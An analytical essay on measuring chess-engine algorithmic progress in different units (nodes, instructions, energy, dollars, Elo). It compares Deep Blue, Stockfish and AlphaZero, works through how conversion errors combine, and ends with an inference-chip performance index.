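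(22.7 billion × 10,000) ÷ (83,000 × 2,400) = 1.1 million

At 2,500 instructions per Deep Blue position the gain is about 280,000, and at 40,000 it is 4.6 million.

The gains in energy and money depend on which processor runs Stockfish. The Pentium III takes 0.65 seconds to search 83,000 nodes, which would use 20 joules at 30 watts, a made-up figure for its power draw. The server processors that stood in for Stockfish's 2018 machine had a measured power draw of 290 watts and would use 0.4 joules to search the same number of nodes.

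The costs here are in 2021 dollars, adjusted using the US consumer price index, which averaged 160.5 in 1997, 166.6 in 1999 and 271.0 in 2021. A Deep Blue move cost up to $12.04. A move of the same strength cost up to 8.4 millionths of a dollar on the Pentium III and up to 9.2 billionths of a dollar on the AMD 5950X, a desktop processor from around 2021.

| Unit | Gain with Stockfish on the Pentium III | Gain with Stockfish on a recent processor |
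|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 273,000 | 273,000 |
| Instruction equivalents | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| Joules, main chips only | 4,400 | 215,000 |
| 2021 dollars | 1.4 million | 1.3 billion |

Stockfish and its node count are the same in both columns, so the differences come from hardware. Newer processors account for a factor of 49 in energy and about 900 in money. The 1.3 billion figure overstates the algorithmic gain because it includes two decades of progress in chip manufacturing.

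The Pentium III column compares machines of nearly the same age, but it doesn't hold the hardware fixed, because neither program can run on the other's machine. The energy gain in that column is 62 times smaller than the gain in nodes, because the Pentium III used 62 times as much energy per position as Deep Blue's chips. Stockfish's better search had to make up for the advantage Deep Blue got from its special-purpose chips.

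The energy figure also leaves out both host computers. If Deep Blue drew 3.5 to 9.5 kilowatts in all and the complete Pentium III computer drew 100 watts, the gain would rise from 4,400 to between 9,600 and 26,000. These wattages are invented. Both prices used to calculate the dollar gain are upper limits, so the true gain could be higher or lower.

### Is 83,000 nodes enough?

A 273,000-fold gain in nodes is suspiciously large, because tests on ordinary computers found gains of 50-fold to 800-fold over the PC programs of the mid-1990s. Both results could be right only if Deep Blue used its nodes far less efficiently than those programs did, but a single Deep Blue chip, slowed to about their speed, beat two of them 10–0.

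Waste in the parallel search doesn't explain the difference either. The 480 chips were equivalent to 38 to 58 chips working alone, which would search 77 to 144 million positions per second, close to the machine's average of 126 million. Diminishing returns explain some of the difference, because Deep Blue's last few doublings of speed may have added little strength.

Stockfish probably needs more than 83,000 nodes. With the slopes that Laskos measured for Houdini, it would need about 500,000. In the forum thread *[Oldies] What's the speed of a recent SF on a 80486-33 MHz ?*, a poster called hammerklavier rated Stockfish 7 at only 2500 to 2600 with about 180,000 nodes per move, while the rating list in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts Stockfish 8 at about 3000 for the same number of nodes. If Stockfish started from hammerklavier's rating and improved at Houdini's slopes,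 it would reach 2850 at 0.7 to 1.3 million nodes. The forum estimate is informal, but like the Houdini data, it implies that Stockfish needs more than 83,000 nodes.

A known bias in the opposite direction comes from the low end of the Stockfish list, where the ratings are based on games between copies of one engine. Such games exaggerate rating differences, so Stockfish may lose less strength at low node counts than the list implies.

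Deep Blue's rating matters less. The same post sets it "a bit arbitrarily" at 2900, which Stockfish reaches at about 101,000 nodes, only a fifth more than it needs for 2850. If Stockfish needs a million nodes, every gain in the table falls by a factor of 12, and the gain in nodes is about 23,000. The ratios between the gains in different units don't change, because all four gains are inversely proportional to the number of nodes Stockfish needs.

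### When conversion errors cancel

Let T be the computing time a program needs per move at the chosen strength, and h the joules or dollars its machine uses per second. The gain is:

gain = (T_old × h_old) ÷ (T_new × h_new)

If both programs run on the same machine, h_old and h_new are the same number and cancel:

gain = T_old ÷ T_new

The value of h doesn't matter when both versions of an engine run on the same processor and load it equally. For example, hippke found that Stockfish 3 needs 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35. The energy gain is also 32-fold, whether the processor draws 50 watts or 200.

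On different hardware, each h has its own error. Let e be the estimated value divided by the true one:

estimated gain = true gain × (e_old ÷ e_new)

If the new machine's figure is exact, e_new is 1 and the full error in the old machine's figure carries over to the measured gain. The same formula applies to instructions per node, where Deep Blue's conversion has an error that Stockfish's count does not.

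Hardware of "the same kind" is often only similar, so the errors only partly cancel. For example, treating MIPS as equivalent on the Ryzen and the 150 MHz Pentium introduces a 2.4-fold error, even though both are ordinary PC processors. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* recommends measuring Stockfish's speed directly on each machine instead of using MIPS or FLOP/s, because this also captures effects such as memory speed.

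The errors of two independent estimates combine. Epoch AI assigns its compute estimates 90 percent ranges of 3-fold, 10-fold or 31-fold in either direction, depending on its confidence. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the range for a ratio of two estimates is the original factor raised to the power √2:

- 3-fold ranges become 4.7-fold.
- 10-fold ranges become 26-fold.
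- 31-fold ranges become about 130-fold.

If both estimates are off by the same factor, the error cancels in their ratio. Two rough estimates made by the same method can therefore give a more accurate ratio than one rough estimate and one precise measurement.

Leela provides a small example of cancellation. No source here rates it at small node counts, so its gain in nodes can't be calculated. But *Measuring hardware overhang* puts Leela at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium under tournament conditions and reports that Stockfish 8 reached that level with about half the compute. On the same Pentium, Leela would therefore also use about twice as much energy and paid machine time as Stockfish 8.

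The network behind that rating must have been much smaller than today's. At one operation per cycle, a 200 MHz processor does 36 billion operations in three minutes, enough for 12 evaluations with AlphaZero's network or two with BT4. According to the post, Leela also lost more strength than Stockfish on slower machines, especially without a GPU. So we can't apply the twofold difference on a Pentium to a modern graphics card.

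### The largest errors

The table ranks the sources of error by the largest factor found in the earlier cases. For numerical precision, it uses the effect on the TPU's speed.

| Source of error | Case | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Price basis | Deep Blue's price spread over four years of use or over six games | 1,460 |
| Accounting boundary | AlphaZero's training operations with or without self-play | 380–550 |
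| Instructions per node | Deep Blue at 2,500 or 40,000 instructions per position | 16 |
| Peak or sustained rate | Deep Blue at 1 billion or 126 million positions per second | 8 |
| Numerical precision | A TPU working with 8-bit or 16-bit integers | 4 |

How much each choice matters depends on the question. Price basis affects only costs, and the training boundary doesn't affect comparisons of play between programs that had no training run. When the gain over Deep Blue is measured in instructions, the number of instructions per position matters most, and it was the main reason the gain for Deep Junior ranged from 13-fold to 533-fold.

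Inflation contributes little to the price error. Adjusting for it changes the gain on the Pentium III by 4 percent, because Deep Blue and the Pentium III are two years apart. For the 5950X, the adjustment changes the gain by 69 percent, which is still tiny compared with the effect of choosing between four years and six games.

Precision has a larger effect when someone uses an operation count to estimate energy. Treating AlphaZero's 8-bit operations as 16-bit floating-point ones could overestimate its energy use by a factor of up to 13. Measuring the power directly avoids this error.

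The boundary is also harder to draw than it appears in the table. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano lists opening books, endgame tables and learned heuristics as complications because people made some of them with large computers. A test that runs a modern engine on a simulated old PC doesn't count that earlier computation.

### Grace's unit was Elo

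The studies that used chess as evidence of progress chose quite different units. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) mostly used Elo ratings. *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, from the report's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. One of the rating lists Grace used comes close to this definition, because it gives every engine time equivalent to 40 minutes for 40 moves on a 2.4 GHz Athlon.

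Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points per year over four decades. Grace credits hardware with about half of this but calls the estimates of its effect very noisy. They disagree about how many points a doubling of speed is worth:

- **Search depth:** One pair of researchers estimated that an engine needs six times the speed to search one ply deeper. In Ken Thompson's experiments with his program Belle, a ply was worth about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000. Together, these figures give 77 points per doubling.
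- **A change of test computers:** In 2008 the Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. After subtracting estimates for the other changes, Grace attributes 0 to 30 points to the doubled speed.
- **Forum folklore:** Programmers on forums assumed about 60 points.

When Elo is converted into compute, the measured efficiency gain depends heavily on how many points each doubling of compute adds. If software contributed 25 points per year, it contributed 250 in a decade. That same improvement equals a 9-fold reduction in the compute needed for a given strength at 77 points per doubling, an 18-fold reduction at 60, and about a 320-fold reduction at 30.

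The share of the gain credited to hardware also depends on how many Elo points each doubling of processor speed adds. Suppose speed doubled every 18 months. At 30 points per doubling, hardware added 20 points per year, or 40 percent of the 50-point annual gain. At 60 points per doubling, it added 40 points per year, or 80 percent. At 77 points per doubling, it added about 51 points per year, which slightly exceeds the total gain and leaves none to credit to software.

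Grace considered this last result implausible. The older version of the engine Rybka was rated about 200 points below a later version on equivalent hardware, so software had clearly improved. The figure of 77 also comes from weak programs, and Thompson found that the gain per ply shrank above a rating of 2000.

On truly fixed hardware, joules and dollars would have given Grace the same gains as computing time, because the conversion factor cancels. Elo has the further advantage of needing no estimate of the work per position. But Elo gains can't be compared with improvements in other fields until someone converts them, which brings back most of the uncertainty. Grace also notes that a trend can slow down in one measure while speeding up in another. As speed repeatedly doubles, the number of positions grows exponentially while the rating grows roughly linearly.

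### What positions per second did to Thompson and colleagues' result

Thompson and colleagues measured computing power in different units for chess and Go, so the slopes relating playing strength to computing power describe different resources in the two games.

Thompson and colleagues found a slope of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in chess speed, with speed accounting for 88 percent of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.88). But ratings and speed both rose over time, which can produce a high R² even if one didn't cause the other. When they compared changes from one system to the next, the slope fell to 93 points and the R² to 0.03. Making up a 200-point gap would take 6.7 times the speed under the first slope and about 140 times under the second. With such a low R², the second slope is too uncertain to use as a correction, but it shows that 242 isn't a dependable constant.

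In instruction equivalents, each position would have counted as 10,000 instructions for Deep Blue and 2,500 for a PC program. Deep Blue's computing power relative to the PC program is then four times as high as when measured in positions. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, this raises Deep Blue's expected rating by 146 points.

The 2018 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish is a harsher test. AlphaZero won by about 52 Elo points. Applying the 242-point slope to each ratio between the two machines gives very different predictions:

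| Unit | AlphaZero ÷ Stockfish | Predicted lead, Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | 0.001 | −726 |
| Operations against instructions | 930–1,860 | +718 to +791 |
| Energy, whole server | 0.84–1.04 | −18 to +4 |

Energy comes closest by far to predicting AlphaZero's strength. This is only one match, and the slope comes from position counts, so it isn't evidence that joules generally predict strength. But AlphaZero looks like an exception in the chess data largely because of the unit. Measured in operations, it would be an exception in the opposite direction, weaker than its computing power would predict.

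Money would have been a poor unit for the same study. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the cost of chess systems peaked with Deep Blue, while strength kept rising. Cheaper chips and better software explain this change, but a trend of strength against cost in the later systems could suggest that spending less makes a program stronger.

### An index that includes memory and communication

Epoch AI has recently moved away from operation counts for rating chips for inference, the running of trained AI models. It published its Inference Performance Index for this purpose on 9 November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) describes an earlier Epoch AI model of the cost of running language models, which included limits on arithmetic,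 memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay.

The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in a fixed workload. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, each request has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this workload, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, which is much larger than its advantage in peak 8-bit operations per second.

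The choice of unit also changes the measured growth rate of the whole industry. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports 4.6-fold growth in capacity by the index and 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit compute. The iXBT article gives a 90 percent range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the first figure, between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The two growth figures differ by a factor of 1.8, which is small compared with the differences in the chess comparisons because the chips are of similar types.

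The reasoning behind the index fits chess hardware well, because peak arithmetic rarely limited these machines on its own:

- **Deep Blue** had a communication limit, because its host could not send work to the chips fast enough.
- **AlphaZero's TPUs** could evaluate about 123,000 positions per second at their peak. If the search had sent positions one at a time, reading the weights from memory would have limited the four chips to about 5,800.
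- **Stockfish's NNUE** does little arithmetic but reads many weights. For one quiet move, the older network reads 12,288 weights of two bytes each. At 250 million positions per second, that is 6.1 trillion bytes per second if every position needs such an update. The RTX 5090's memory delivers only 1.8 trillion, so most of Stockfish's weights must come from small, fast memories inside the processor.

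The index's numbers don't apply to chess, however. It rates chips for serving many independent requests with long stored texts, while a chess match involves a single search in which earlier evaluations determine which position to evaluate next. Evaluating more positions at once helps only if the search can choose useful ones in advance. AlphaZero's self-play is closer to the workload the index measures, because thousands of chips generated separate games and total output mattered more than the delay on any one move.

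For ordinary processors, chess programmers already have a simpler index of this kind, the measured speed of one fixed engine. It covers arithmetic, memory and communication without modelling them separately. Measuring speed also avoids an error that affects Epoch AI's index. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that when Epoch AI checked the index against the language model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the calculated value.

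A benchmark that runs a fixed engine can't rate Deep Blue, because Deep Blue's chips could not run Stockfish. The workload would have to be defined by a result, such as choosing a move at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue took about 180 seconds to do this. The Pentium III running Stockfish 8 would take 0.65 seconds if 83,000 nodes are enough, or eight seconds if a million are needed. An index based on that workload would rate the Pentium III, a desktop processor from 1999, between 23 and 275 times as high as Deep Blue, but most of the difference would come from Stockfish, which did not exist in 1999.
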